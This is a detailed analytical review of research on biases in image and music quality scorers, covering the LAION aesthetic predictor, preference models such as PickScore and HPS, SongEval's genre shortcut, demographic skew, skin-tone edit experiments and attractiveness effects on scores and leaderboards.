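In July 2025, Krea released FLUX.1 Krea, an open image generator intended to avoid the "AI look" of shiny surfaces, waxy skin and heavily blurred backgrounds. Krea (2025) found that the LAION predictor leaned strongly towards women, blurred backgrounds, overly soft textures and bright images. This finding comes from practice, but other evidence supports parts of it. Merchant and colleagues found bright product shots among the high scorers, and Taylor and colleagues found that captions mentioning women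 were overrepresented among images scoring 6.5 or higher.

Background blur may raise a photograph's score even when it doesn't make the picture better. Before phones could imitate it, photographers usually needed a wide-aperture lens to get it, so it was probably more common in the work of serious photographers than in casual snapshots. A model trained on contest photographs could then learn to reward the blur itself. Lee, Millon and colleagues warn in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that aesthetic and quality filters may also reject a blurry image even when the photographer used motion blur or softness on purpose. The same model could overrate background blur and reject deliberate blur across the whole picture, since a portrait with a blurred background still has a sharp subject.

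### Photorealism or the AI look?

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor is more accurately described as "a measure of photorealism" than as a measure of aesthetic quality. They suggest this may be because about 60% of its training images were photographs. Baidu, by contrast, reports in the *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* that the predictor gives disproportionately high scores to AI-generated images, anime and casual snapshots, and blames training data from AI-art communities. Anime is far from photorealistic, so the two descriptions can't both be entirely right.

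Baidu's evidence is limited to a small set of hand-picked images and where each one's score fell within the company's own collection. This shows that some anime pictures and snapshots score very well, but not that most do. The set covered photographs, snapshots, black-and-white pictures and anime, so the claim about AI-generated images has even less support. Baidu also relied on its own judgement of the pictures to decide which scores were too high.

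But Taylor and colleagues' own figures are also hard to reconcile with a preference for photorealism. The museum's European paintings scored 6.5 or higher almost seven times as often as its photographs did. Impressionist paintings, with their visible brushstrokes, had a slightly higher median score than Realist ones. Hokusai and Hiroshige, whose woodblock prints use outlines and areas of flat colour, had more images at 6.5 or higher than any other artists in the museum's collection. Many of the museum's photographs are old and have no colour, which may have lowered their scores, but this doesn't explain why the woodblock prints scored so well.

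The results are more consistent with a predictor that rewards recognisable scenes and people, whether or not they look like photographs. Taylor and colleagues also examined a random sample of images from all three sources. All 27 images that scored 6.5 or higher showed nature, cities or people. Of the 40 that scored below 5.5, half showed inanimate objects and seven were abstract. This would help explain the high scores for anime, which usually shows people in recognisable settings. Recognisable content does not guarantee a high score, though. Dalí often painted impossible scenes with great precision, yet his median score of 5.17 was lower than Picasso's.

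The mixed training data could help explain why both photographs and AI-style pictures do well, though not in the way either team suggests. A scorer does not rate photographs highly just because its training data contains many of them. Suppose a scorer could detect only whether an image was a photograph or AI-generated. Ordinary least-squares training would make it give each kind its average rating in the training data. If photographs averaged 5.4 and AI-generated images averaged 6.0, the AI-generated images would score 0.6 higher whether they made up 34% of the data or 3%.

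The relevant figures are therefore each source's average rating and the features that went with high ratings there, but neither team compared these. Each source's share of the data does matter for features that appear in both, such as soft textures, because the predictor's single weight for a feature has to fit all the data. It is plausible but untested that a bright, smooth AI-generated portrait could then gain from some features that contest voters liked and others that AI enthusiasts liked. A direct test would be to retrain the predictor without the AI-generated images and score the same anime pictures again. This would take little compute because the predictor is so small, but neither team reports trying it.

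Snapshots need a separate explanation because they are photographs, which the AI-art volunteers did not rate. Images may score higher simply because they show people. In Taylor and colleagues' sample, 20 of the 30 images scoring between 5.5 and 6.5 were pictures of people. Baidu's collection also contains slides, diagrams and screenshots, and an ordinary holiday photo could rank well above these without being especially good.

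### Newer scorers and black-and-white photographs

Baidu also examined two newer scorers built on vision-language models, UniPercept and ArtiMuse, the second of which uses a model with 8 billion parameters. Both agreed with Baidu's annotators better than the LAION predictor did, with rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.43 against 0.29. But in Baidu's hand-picked set, both gave most of their top scores to black-and-white photographs. They also overrated some everyday snapshots, including, in ArtiMuse's case, pictures of amateur dance groups in public parks.

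This tendency seems opposite to that of the LAION predictor, which gave its lowest scores to images lacking colour. The two findings are not strictly comparable, because those images were also full of text. Still, a developer who replaced the LAION predictor with this scorer might see more black-and-white photographs in the training set, even if they kept the same share of images.

One likely reason black-and-white photographs score high is that black and white is now usually a deliberate choice. Photographers use it for portraits, street photography and other work they take seriously, so in a modern collection it tends to go with skill. If removing the colour from a dull snapshot raises its score, the model is using black and white as a shortcut for quality. Baidu compared different photographs, so its examples can't separate the effect of missing colour from that of the subjects and lighting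 that often accompany it. Scoring each photograph in both colour and black and white would isolate the effect of colour.

Baidu built its own scorer, ERNIE-Image-Aes, by fine-tuning ArtiMuse on a wider range of images, including posters, anime, film photographs and snapshots. Baidu found that models trained on narrower collections consistently failed on unfamiliar kinds of image. It reports that the new scorer no longer overrates poor snapshots and still gives high scores to good anime. But the evidence for this comes from the same hand-picked images and from a test set that Baidu's annotators ranked by the same method as the training data.

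### Genre as a shortcut in music

Models that score music have a similar problem, so it is not limited to images or to CLIP. *Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied SongEval, a widely used model that predicts how people would rate a song. Developers use such models to filter music collections and to train music generators. Of SongEval's 2,399 training songs, 1,131 were pop, with an average rating of 3.50, and 67 were jazz, with an average of 2.44.

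The people who rated these songs may have been fair. Raters in this field often score AI-generated music, and generators may be worse at jazz than at pop. But a model trained on those ratings can still learn to give jazz low scores even when it is good.

Zhang and colleagues give a precise definition of this kind of shortcut. Let y be a song's rating, g its genre and q everything about it that affects its quality. Genre is a shortcut when

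I(y; g | q) > 0

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing the genre helps predict the rating when the quality, q, is known. It is zero if equally good jazz and pop songs tend to get equal ratings. The same definition would work for images, with black and white or an AI-generated look in place of genre. Nobody can measure q separately from people's judgements, so the researchers had to test for the shortcut indirectly.

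They first scored real recordings from two collections, with equal numbers from each of ten genres. In one collection, pop averaged about 3.5 and jazz less than 2.5, close to their averages in the training data. They then trained a small classifier to tell pop from other music, and used its output to measure how much each recording resembled pop. The more a recording resembled pop, the higher SongEval tended to score it, with a rank correlation of 0.81 in one collection and 0.88 in the other.

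Neither result rules out that the pop recordings really were better. To check this, Zhang and colleagues used comparisons in which people had chosen between two pieces of music. The table shows how often the first genre won according to SongEval and according to people.

| Comparison | SongEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pop against jazz | 62% | 46% |
| Pop against classical | 81% | 68% |
| Pop against rock | 77% | 65% |
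| Pop against hip-hop | 82% | 83% |
| Jazz against classical | 44% | 60% |

People slightly preferred jazz to pop, but SongEval scored pop higher. It also overrated pop relative to classical and rock, though not relative to hip-hop. Overrating pop can't explain the last row, which suggests that the model underrates jazz in particular.

The researchers then retrained SongEval with two changes. One gave more weight to songs whose ratings the model predicted badly, and the other penalised differences in accuracy between genres. The two correlations with pop-likeness fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and from 0.88 to 0.68, while agreement with people's choices rose from 68.7% to 71.5%. Pop's win rate against jazz dropped to 46%, the same as in the human comparisons. But its win rates rose to 84% against classical and 81% against rock, both further from what people chose.

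## Which groups of people do the scores favour?

The people in a picture can act as a shortcut feature, just as its colours or subject can. If contest voters gave high ratings to portraits of women, a scorer trained on those votes might raise the score of any picture with a woman in it. This would cause demographic skew, a systematic difference between groups of people in how high images of them score or how many of those images a filter keeps.

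The clearest evidence of skew in the LAION predictor's scores concerns gender. Its highest-scoring images have captions that mention women more often than chance would predict. The evidence on race is much weaker. Researchers have found that two preference models, HPS and ImageReward, rank images of White people highest, but they did not publish the same test for the LAION predictor.

### Who the captions mention

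Taylor and colleagues searched the captions of the LAION-Aesthetics images for words that name groups of people. They compared the full collection of 1.2 billion images scoring at least 4.5 with the 625,000 that score at least 6.5. For each word they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more or less often two things occur together than they would by chance:

PMI = log( P(word and high score) / (P(word) × P(high score)) )

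P(word) is the share of all captions that contain the word, and P(high score) is the share of all images that score at least 6.5. The fraction inside the logarithm equals the word's share of the top captions divided by its share of all captions. If the two shares are equal, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is 0. A positive PMI means the word is more common in the top captions than in all captions, and a negative PMI means it is less common.

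The word "white", for example, had a PMI of −0.95. Taylor and colleagues do not state the base of their logarithm. The word was 0.39 times as common in the top subset as in the whole collection if they used natural logarithms, or 0.52 times as common if they used base 2. It appeared in 9,617 of the top captions. Without any skew, it would have appeared in about 24,900 (natural logarithms) or 18,600 (base 2).

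The search for "Latino" and its variants also gave a PMI of −0.95, but it matched only 26 of the top captions, compared with the 67 or 50 expected by chance. Readers therefore need the number of captions to interpret the PMI.

| Search term | Captions among images at 6.5 or higher |
|---|---|
| Woman, women | 15,706 |
| White | 9,617 |
| Gay | 102 |
| Latino and variants | 26 |
| Lesbian | 20 |
| Transgender | 9 |
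| Bisexual | 2 |
| Non-binary | 0 |

The search for "woman" or "women" had the highest PMI and the most matches, about one in 40 of the top captions. Mentions of Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were also over-represented, while mentions of men, Jews, Muslims and LGBTQ+ people were under-represented. Mentions of Asian and African people did better than mentions of Latino, Caucasian and European people.

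The number of images falls so steeply near the top of the scale that a small difference in how the scorer rates two groups can cause a large difference in their representation at 6.5. By a rough calculation from LAION's counts, a group whose images all scored between 0.1 and 0.2 points lower would have a PMI of about −0.95 at 6.5.

### What a caption search misses

Captions often leave out majority identities. Someone who posts a photograph of a White man giving a speech will probably write "man giving a speech", but might mention the race of a Black or Asian speaker. Taylor and colleagues point out that this makes the race results hard to interpret. The low PMI for "Caucasian" could mean that images of White people score poorly, or only that the few captions using the word accompany unusual pictures. The same problem applies to sexuality, because captions rarely mention that someone is straight.

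Some of the words can also describe things other than people. Based on its PMI, "white" appears in 3% to 4% of all captions in the collection, which is more than the share of top captions that mention women. Most of these captions probably describe white dresses, walls and backgrounds, not people. "African" can describe an elephant or a sunset, and "Hindu" or "Buddhist" can describe a temple. The predictor gives high scores to landscapes and cityscapes, so some of the apparent advantage of these groups could come from scenery.

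Even when a caption refers to a person, the pictures of different groups can differ in other ways. For example, captions that mention women might accompany more posed portraits, and captions that mention Muslims more news photographs. A scorer that responded only to lighting and composition could then produce much the same pattern. The cause matters to a developer who wants to correct the skew, but not to one who only wants to know what a filter does to a collection, because the top subset contains the same people either way.

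Taylor and colleagues link the result for women to the "male gaze" in Western art. They cite the critic John Berger, who argued that painters depicted women to flatter an assumed male viewer. The nude and lingerie contests that drew many votes on DPChallenge fit this account. But the caption counts measure only how often women appear, not how the pictures depict them. Attractive faces may also raise scores, whatever the viewer's gender.

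Being over-represented is not necessarily an advantage. Taylor and colleagues warn that including more images of women in training data could worsen the problem of people using image generators to make sexual pictures of women without their consent. They compare the top subset to a *Playboy* photograph of the model Lena Forsén, which researchers digitised in 1973 to test image compression. It became a standard test image, and the engineering organisation IEEE banned it from its publications only in 2024. The warning is plausible, but Taylor and colleagues did not test whether aesthetic filtering makes a generator more likely to produce non-consensual sexual images.

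### Images that differ mainly in race or gender

Researchers can separate a person's effect on a score from that of the rest of the picture by using counterfactual images, which are made to differ mainly in one attribute, such as perceived race or gender. Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used three collections of them in *Bias at the End of the Score*. CausalFace contains faces that vary in race, gender, age and pose. SocialCounterfactuals shows people in the settings of particular occupations, and PAIRS shows them in a range of professions and environments.

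The researchers tested three preference models (PickScore, ImageReward and HPS) and two models that measure how well an image fits a text (CLIP and VQAScore). VQAScore asks a vision-language model whether an image shows what the text describes and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. All five need a prompt as well as an image. The prompts took the form "A photo of a trustworthy person" or "A photo of a nurse", with dozens of adjectives and occupations.

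For each model, collection and prompt, the researchers fitted a linear regression:

s = β₀ + β₁ρ + β₂γ + β₃(ρ × γ) + ε

Here s is the image's score, ρ is the person's perceived race, γ is their perceived gender and ε is whatever the formula leaves unexplained. The last coefficient, β₃, allows the gap between women and men to differ by race. The researchers first rescaled each model's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 so they could compare models with different scales. If β₂ is 0.5 for a prompt, images of women score half a standard deviation higher than images of men.

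Many of the coefficients for race and gender were statistically significant. If the scores measured only quality, these coefficients should be close to zero, since the images in a set are meant to be otherwise alike. With so many prompts, some coefficients would pass the researchers' 5% test by chance, so patterns across prompts are better evidence than any single coefficient.

### Scores that follow the job market

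The largest gender gaps came from prompts that named an occupation. These prompts filled an average of 27.4 of the top 30 places when Magid and colleagues ranked prompts by the size of the gap, and 23.4 when they ranked them by how much the gap depended on race.

The gap tended to follow employment figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, with faces of the majority gender in a job scoring higher. However, men's faces also scored higher for a substantial number of jobs done mostly by women, while women's faces did not have the same advantage in jobs done mostly by men.

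The scores depend partly on how well an image fits its prompt, which may explain much of the result. A picture of a face gives few clues about someone's job apart from traits such as gender. Women make up 47.1% of US workers, so if 90% of an occupation's workers are women, a randomly chosen female worker is about ten times as likely as a male one to have that job. A model that has learned such statistics will score a woman's face as a better match for the occupation's name. The smaller gaps in SocialCounterfactuals, where uniforms and backgrounds also give clues about the job, support this explanation.

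This kind of guess is reasonable for a model that matches captions to pictures, but it makes the score a poor measure of quality. An accurate caption already establishes that the man in a photograph is a nurse. If a developer filtered captioned photographs with one of these models, a good picture of a male nurse could still score lower than an equally good picture of a female nurse and be removed, leaving the training data more stereotyped than the original collection.

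The LAION predictor takes no prompt, so it gives a face the same score whether the caption contains "nurse" or "pilot". It could still favour women in general, or women in certain kinds of clothing.

### Which races rank highest

Magid and colleagues also ranked the images in each counterfactual set by score and averaged the ranks for each racial group. HPS and ImageReward generally placed images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest. Among White people, men ranked above women. The order stayed the same with negative prompts such as "dishonest", so the models were not simply associating White people with good qualities.

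VQAScore, by contrast, ranked images of White people above those of Black people when the prompt was positive, but below them when it was negative. This looks more like a stereotype about character than a general preference for one group's images. CLIP usually ranked images of Black people last. The differences between groups were smaller for CLIP, PickScore and VQAScore than for HPS and ImageReward.

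An average rank shows how consistently one group outscores another, but not by how much. If the image of a White person scored a hundredth of a standard deviation higher than the others in every set, White people would have a perfect average rank, yet a filter would keep nearly equal shares of each group. The researchers did not report how many images of each group would pass a given cut-off, so their results show a consistent order, but not how much it would change a training set.

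The matching is also imperfect. Magid and colleagues acknowledge that images in the same set often differ in earrings, facial hair or small background details. Random differences matter less because they average out over many sets. But a generator may consistently give one group different lighting or expressions, and the regression would then attribute their effect to race. The results are similar across three collections, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, though all three could share some of the same systematic differences.

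### No matched-image result for the LAION predictor

Magid and colleagues list the LAION predictor among their models in *Bias at the End of the Score*, but the supplement gives counterfactual regression results only for PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, VQAScore and CLIP. The finding that White people rank highest therefore does not cover the scorer that selected the LAION-Aesthetics images.

The paper's results for the LAION predictor come from another experiment, in which the researchers adjusted a generator's starting noise to raise each model's score. When they maximised the LAION score, a classifier still labelled 91.5% of the Black subjects as Black, compared with 15.2% for ImageReward and 11.9% for HPS. It still labelled 63.6% of the White subjects as White, compared with 99.1% for HPS. This is evidence against the LAION predictor strongly favouring White subjects. But the experiment shows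 which changes raise a generated image's score, not how a filter would treat photographs of different people.

### Changing the skin in one photograph

Editing a single photograph gives much tighter control than comparing matched images. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, changed only the lightness of the skin and left the face, pose and background unchanged. The edits used CIELAB, a colour system in which lightness is separate from colour and runs from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Xu made each person's skin 5, 10 and 15 points lighter and darker, which gave seven versions of every picture, including the original.

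The test covered 210 photographs of real faces and 54 faces generated by SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion. Xu scored all the versions with the LAION predictor and three preference models: PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 (which Magid and colleagues also used). Xu gave the preference models the neutral prompt "a photo".

If a scorer favours darker skin, its scores should rise when an image is edited to darken the skin and fall when it is edited to lighten it. If both kinds of edit lower the score, the graph of score against lightness is an upside-down U with the original at the top. Xu summarises each graph with two numbers, the fidelity index and the asymmetry. The fidelity index is positive when edits in both directions tend to lower the score. The asymmetry is negative when the darker versions score better than the lighter ones, and positive when the lighter versions score better.

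On the generated faces, the LAION predictor's scores seemed to favour darker skin, with an asymmetry of −0.211 and a fidelity index close to zero. On the real faces, the asymmetry was +0.032, slightly favouring lighter skin, and the fidelity index rose to 0.074. The upside-down U therefore appeared only with real photographs.

Xu also measured how repeatedly choosing the highest-scoring of four candidate images would change skin tone, compared with choosing at random. The table gives the change in degrees on a scale that dermatologists use, where 26 degrees is about one step on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale of skin types. Negative numbers mean darker skin.

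| Scorer | Asymmetry, generated faces | Asymmetry, real faces | Change from selection, generated faces | Change from selection, real faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | −0.211 | +0.032 | −26.1° | +0.2° |
| PickScore | −0.051 | −0.008 | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| HPSv2 | −0.0027 | +0.0022 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| ImageReward | +0.014 | +0.016 | −0.2° | −1.3° |

Results from generated faces may not carry over to photographs. The LAION predictor strongly favoured dark skin on generated faces, but its selection effect on real faces was too small to distinguish from zero. On real faces, HPSv2's effect reversed direction, while PickScore's shrank but kept the same direction.

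HPSv2's scores usually differ by only a few hundredths from one image to another, so its raw numbers can't be compared with those of other scorers. Xu describes HPSv2's response to skin lightness as negligible because its asymmetry is so small, but on real faces HPSv2 had the largest selection effect of the four scorers. Rescaling the scores, as Magid and colleagues did, would have made them comparable.

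### Why did the generated faces give a different answer?

The study compared each face with edited versions of itself, and darkening the skin raised the score even though the rest of the picture stayed the same. Xu attributes this to the way SDXL renders people with different skin tones, because it may also change the lighting or composition. Those changes cannot directly explain the result, though they would be a good explanation if the study had compared one generated person with another.

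A more likely reason is that the generated faces had a different starting point. If SDXL made skin too bright or too shiny, for example, darkening it might have made the picture look better. The same edit also changed the measured skin tone more on the generated faces, by 3.35 degrees for each point of added lightness, compared with 2.05 degrees on the real ones. This could have enlarged the effect, but it would not explain a change of direction.

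The remaining preference for lighter skin on real faces is small, but Xu found that it was unlikely to be due to chance, even after correcting for the number of tests. A difference of 0.032 points between two skin tones would matter more for a strict filter than for a loose one. Going by LAION's counts, lowering every score by that amount would remove about 6% of the images that pass a cut-off of 5, and nearly a fifth of those that pass 6.5.

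### The background, hue and blur controls

The upside-down U has at least two possible explanations. The scorers might respond to skin tone in particular, or they might give lower scores to any altered photograph. To distinguish between these, Xu made three other kinds of edit, none aimed at skin tone, to the same 210 real photographs.

In the background control, Xu changed the lightness of everything except the skin, by the same amounts as before. The hue control rotated the hue of every colour in the image by up to 30 degrees without changing its lightness. The blur control softened the whole image, either with a standard blur filter or by shrinking it and enlarging it again. In the table, a positive number means that the edits lowered the score.

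| Scorer | Skin lightness | Background lightness | Hue | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | 0.074 | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.436 |
| PickScore | 0.088 | 0.108 | 0.095 | −0.354 |
| ImageReward | 0.012 | 0.010 | −0.040 | 0.162 |
| HPSv2 | −0.0008 | −0.0020 | −0.0039 | −0.0132 |

Changing the background lowered scores from the LAION predictor and PickScore about as much as changing the skin did, so their penalty isn't specific to skin. The comparison is not exact, though. For the LAION predictor, the background penalty could plausibly be anywhere from 0.54 to 1.19 times the skin penalty, so the predictor may still be somewhat more sensitive to skin.

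Xu calls this a "fidelity preference", meaning that the scorers favour the unaltered image. But a scorer receives each image without the original, so it must be responding to something visible in the edited picture. It may be responding to a face that no longer matches the light around it. Both the skin and background edits would cause this mismatch. The hue edit would not, because it changed the whole picture. It lowered the LAION predictor's scores only about half as much as either of the other two edits. This comparison is only suggestive, because nobody can say how many degrees of hue are equivalent to 15 points of lightness.

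If the scorers penalised the edited photographs for mismatched lighting, the penalty may be justified, since people would probably also prefer the natural-looking version. Xu did not ask people to rate the edited photographs, so the study cannot show whether the penalty was too heavy. Xu also sees the result as support for Taylor and colleagues' description of the LAION predictor as a measure of photorealism. This support is weak, because a scorer could penalise badly edited photographs and still give high scores to paintings, as the LAION predictor does.

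PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred faces, the opposite of what one would expect from a measure of quality. Xu regards this as a mild sign of reward hacking, in which a high score no longer corresponds to what the score is supposed to measure. Blur may raise the score by hiding noise and compression damage, but this has not been tested. A developer who filtered portraits with PickScore could end up favouring blurred ones.

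The LAION predictor, by contrast, lowered its scores about six times as much for blur as for the skin edits. Xu blurred the faces as well as the backgrounds, so this result is compatible with Krea's finding that the predictor favours blurred backgrounds.

### Do the edits cost some groups more than others?

An average penalty could hide differences between groups. For example, if lightening the skin lowered the scores of Black people's photographs and raised those of White people's, the two effects could cancel out. The 210 photographs included 30 faces from each of seven population groups, so Xu compared how the scores changed in each group.

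Seven groups make 21 pairs, so at the usual 5% threshold about one pair would appear to differ by chance. For the LAION predictor, the difference between East Asian and Indian faces looked significant when Xu tested it alone (p = 0.014). Xu then shuffled the group labels many times and checked how often the random groups differed as much as the real ones. By this test, the LAION predictor showed no reliable group differences in either the size or the direction of the penalty.

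Only HPSv2 showed differences that remained statistically significant after Xu corrected for the number of tests. It scored lighter edits relatively higher for White and Middle Eastern faces and darker edits relatively higher for Black faces, so it does not simply favour lighter skin on everyone. With only 30 faces per group, the study could easily have missed modest differences in the other scorers.

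### Why the body-shape test failed

Xu tried the same approach with body shape, using 54 generated pictures of people. The edits made each person's torso up to 20% narrower or wider while leaving the head and legs mostly unchanged. Scores from the LAION predictor, PickScore and ImageReward all peaked near the middle of this range and fell towards both ends, and none clearly favoured narrower or wider bodies.

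This may not mean that the scorers are neutral about body shape, because the edits also distorted the pictures. An edit can change the lightness of skin without changing any shapes, but widening a torso stretches the pixels. The narrowest and widest versions had the most distortion and the original had none, so a scorer that penalised distortion would produce an upside-down U regardless of how it scored body shape. Within each set of edits, the scores had a correlation of −0.40 with the amount of distortion and almost exactly zero with the measured body width.

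The width measurement was also faulty. It was meant to record torso width relative to the person's outline, but it barely changed when Xu stretched the body. The size of the edit explained only 2% of the variation in measured width, compared with 79% of the variation in measured skin tone on real faces. The near-zero correlation between score and width is therefore uninformative too.

To avoid distortion, Xu then looked at 311 existing photographs of 62 athletes with different builds. Certain body shapes were linked to higher LAION scores, but the link was no longer significant after Xu controlled for height, sex and sport. Build and sport are hard to separate, because weightlifters tend to have different bodies from other athletes and to appear in different surroundings. With only 62 people, the test could not rule out a real preference, and it remains unclear whether the scorers favour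 some body shapes.

### How the findings fit together

A scorer can have both a fidelity preference and a demographic one, although Xu's title contrasts them. Suppose a scorer gives these scores to photographs of two people from different groups.

| | Darker skin | Original | Lighter skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Person B | 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

Both rows form the same upside-down U, so the edits show no preference for lighter or darker skin. Yet person A scores 0.4 points higher in every column, and a filter with a cut-off of 5.2 would keep all of A's pictures and none of B's. Xu's method cannot detect a gap like this because it compares each photograph only with edited versions of itself. According to the paper's text, which is more cautious than its title, the results neither confirm nor refute those of Magid and colleagues.

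Skin lightness is also only one part of how people perceive race, along with facial features and hair. Magid and colleagues decided against classifying people by skin tone, partly because it leaves out hair texture and partly because lighting affects the measurements too much. ImageReward ranked images of White people highest, but Xu found that it had no significant preference for lighter or darker skin on either real or generated faces. HPSv2 ranked generated images of White people highest even though it favoured darker edits of generated faces. Something other than skin lightness must explain these rankings, whether facial features, hair or other differences between the images.

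The prompts also differed. Xu's neutral prompt, "a photo", could not have revealed the link between gender and occupation, or VQAScore's pattern, even if the study had included that model, because VQAScore's pattern depends on whether the prompt is positive or negative.

Mentions of Asian people in captions did relatively well with the LAION predictor, while Asian people ranked lowest with HPS and ImageReward. The results may differ because the scorers were trained on different people's judgements. The caption search also covered any pictures people had posted online, including scenery, while the counterfactual sets held most of the picture constant.

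The most useful next test of the LAION predictor would be to run it on the counterfactual images that Magid and colleagues used. This would take little work, since the predictor needs no prompts and returns one number per image. But those images are generated, and the predictor's response to skin lightness reversed between generated and real faces. A convincing test would therefore also need photographs of real people from different groups, taken with the same camera, lighting and background.

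## Do the scorers mistake an attractive face for a good picture?

A scorer might also respond to the attractiveness of the person in a picture. Psychologists have long documented an attractiveness halo effect, in which people assume that attractive people have unrelated good qualities, such as intelligence. If people also judge pictures of attractive people to be better images, a model trained on their choices could learn to do the same. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) found this tendency in people's rankings and in several preference models, but not clearly in the LAION predictor.

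### How people ranked the faces

The researchers recruited participants online and kept the responses of 47. Each person ranked 20 sets of four faces. Two faces in every set were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, but participants believed that a model had generated all four. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". They then rated how attractive, trustworthy and familiar each face seemed, from 0 to 100.

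Generated faces can have errors such as misshapen eyes, which could make both the face less attractive and the image worse. The main analysis therefore compared only the two photographs in each set, so generator errors could not explain which one ranked higher.

For each participant, the researchers subtracted the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one and averaged the differences. The averages tended to be positive, meaning that more attractive faces ranked higher, under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic one (p = 0.0006). They were larger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028). Trustworthy-looking faces also tended to rank higher, though the evidence was weaker. Familiarity made no significant difference.

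Photographs can still differ in quality, and flattering light could improve both the picture and the sitter's looks. Mannering and colleagues point out that none of the photographs had the dataset's "blurry" label, but this label is unreliable. Wu, Bezold and colleagues compared the labels on duplicate faces in CelebA, the dataset's parent collection (*Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, 2022). Of its 40 labels, "blurry" was the least consistent, with about half as many conflicts as random labelling would produce. Some conflicts may be legitimate, because copies of a picture can be compressed differently.

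The order of the questions is another weakness. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so placing a face first may have led them to rate it more highly. An earlier experiment by Makowski, Te and colleagues, in *Too beautiful to be fake*, avoided this problem. Its 145 participants rated 109 real faces, then were falsely told that about half were AI-generated and judged which ones were real.

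Men were more likely to judge a face real if they found it attractive, while women more often judged both the most and the least attractive faces real. Mannering and colleagues describe a strong linear relationship between attractiveness and judged realness, but it explained only about 2% of the variation and was not linear for women. Looking real is also only one part of image quality.

The p-values in the ranking study show that chance is an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure how much attractiveness mattered. The comparison between instructions is also less reliable than the main result, because it splits 47 people into two groups.

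### A simulated leaderboard

Mannering and colleagues also used the rankings to estimate how attractiveness could affect a leaderboard. Sites such as LMArena show users images from two generators and ask which they prefer. They turn the choices into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. If two competitors have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

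The researchers formed one team from the less attractive photographs and another from the more attractive generated faces. Each team started at 1,500 points, and the winner of each comparison took points from the loser. Over 10,000 simulations with the comparisons in random order, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead on average, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. The researchers then repeated this with more attractive photographs and less attractive generated faces.

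| | Less attractive photographs | More attractive photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean attractiveness of photographs | 34.1 | 63.5 |
| Mean attractiveness of generated faces | 67.9 | 53.7 |
| Result under fidelity instruction | Generated faces lead by 117 | Generated faces lead by 3 |
| Result under aesthetic instruction | Generated faces lead by 131 | Photographs lead by 24 |
| Result for all participants | Generated faces lead by 124 | Photographs lead by 12 |

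The photographs' lead was small partly because their advantage in attractiveness was only 10 points, compared with 34 for the generated faces in the first simulation. Based on a straight line through the two overall results, generated faces would lead by about 19 Elo points if attractiveness were equal, enough to win 53% of comparisons. This rough estimate suggests that participants saw little difference in quality between the photographs and the generated faces. The simulation therefore shows that attractiveness can decide between images of similar quality, but it doesn't show that attractiveness can outweigh a large difference in quality.

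The researchers chose the teams using the participants' own attractiveness ratings, so the question-order problem applies here too. They present the result as a possible weakness of leaderboards, not as one the study measured.

Attractiveness could distort a real leaderboard only if some generators produced more attractive faces than others. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) found that some do. In the study, 550 US adults rated generated and photographed faces from 1 to 7. The average face from each of 23 generators scored 0.34 to 2.06 points higher than the average photograph. Real leaderboards include many images without faces, which would weaken any effect.

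### Editing one attribute at a time

Mannering and colleagues tested the scorers on edited versions of 100 CelebA-HQ faces. The dataset labels each face for 40 attributes, including blond hair, glasses and "attractive". The researchers used an editing model to strengthen or weaken one attribute at a time, making four versions per attribute for each face, or 16,000 images in total. They then measured how closely each scorer's output followed the strength of the edit, using the caption "a photo of a face" for models that needed one.

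| Scorer | Correlation with "attractive" | Rank among 40 attributes | Other strong correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st | Chubby −0.58, oval face 0.49 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st | Young 0.56, oval face 0.55 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st | Oval face 0.47, chubby −0.45 |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st | Pointy nose 0.49, chubby −0.46 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th | Narrow eyes −0.39, necklace −0.34 |
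| LAION predictor | Not reported | Below 5th | Blond hair 0.37, pointy nose 0.35 |
| CLIP | Not reported | Below 5th | Heavy makeup −0.33, bushy eyebrows 0.33 |

Attractiveness combines many features, unlike an attribute such as glasses. Making a face more attractive may also make it look younger and slimmer, and several of the models reward those changes separately. The editing model may also have changed the quality of the picture, as Mannering and colleagues acknowledge. The test therefore cannot show that the models respond to attractiveness itself. However, when the researchers tuned generators to raise HPSv2.1 or PickScore scores, the faces became more attractive.

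One example suggests that an attractive face can sometimes outweigh visible flaws. Researchers asked Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, for an attractive face. They blurred the result and had GPT-Image-2, a much newer model, restore it as an unattractive face. The attractive face had misshapen irises and odd teeth, while the unattractive one had no obvious errors. PickScore, HPSv2.1, MPS and ImageReward all scored the attractive face higher. The researchers built this pair as an illustration, so it does not show how often this happens.

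Mannering and colleagues repeated the test with no caption, with a caption naming the edited attribute, and with a description that a language model wrote for each image. The descriptions generally weakened the link between score and attractiveness, perhaps because they gave the scorer more details to check against the picture. They removed the link entirely for ImageReward, but not for the other four preference models.

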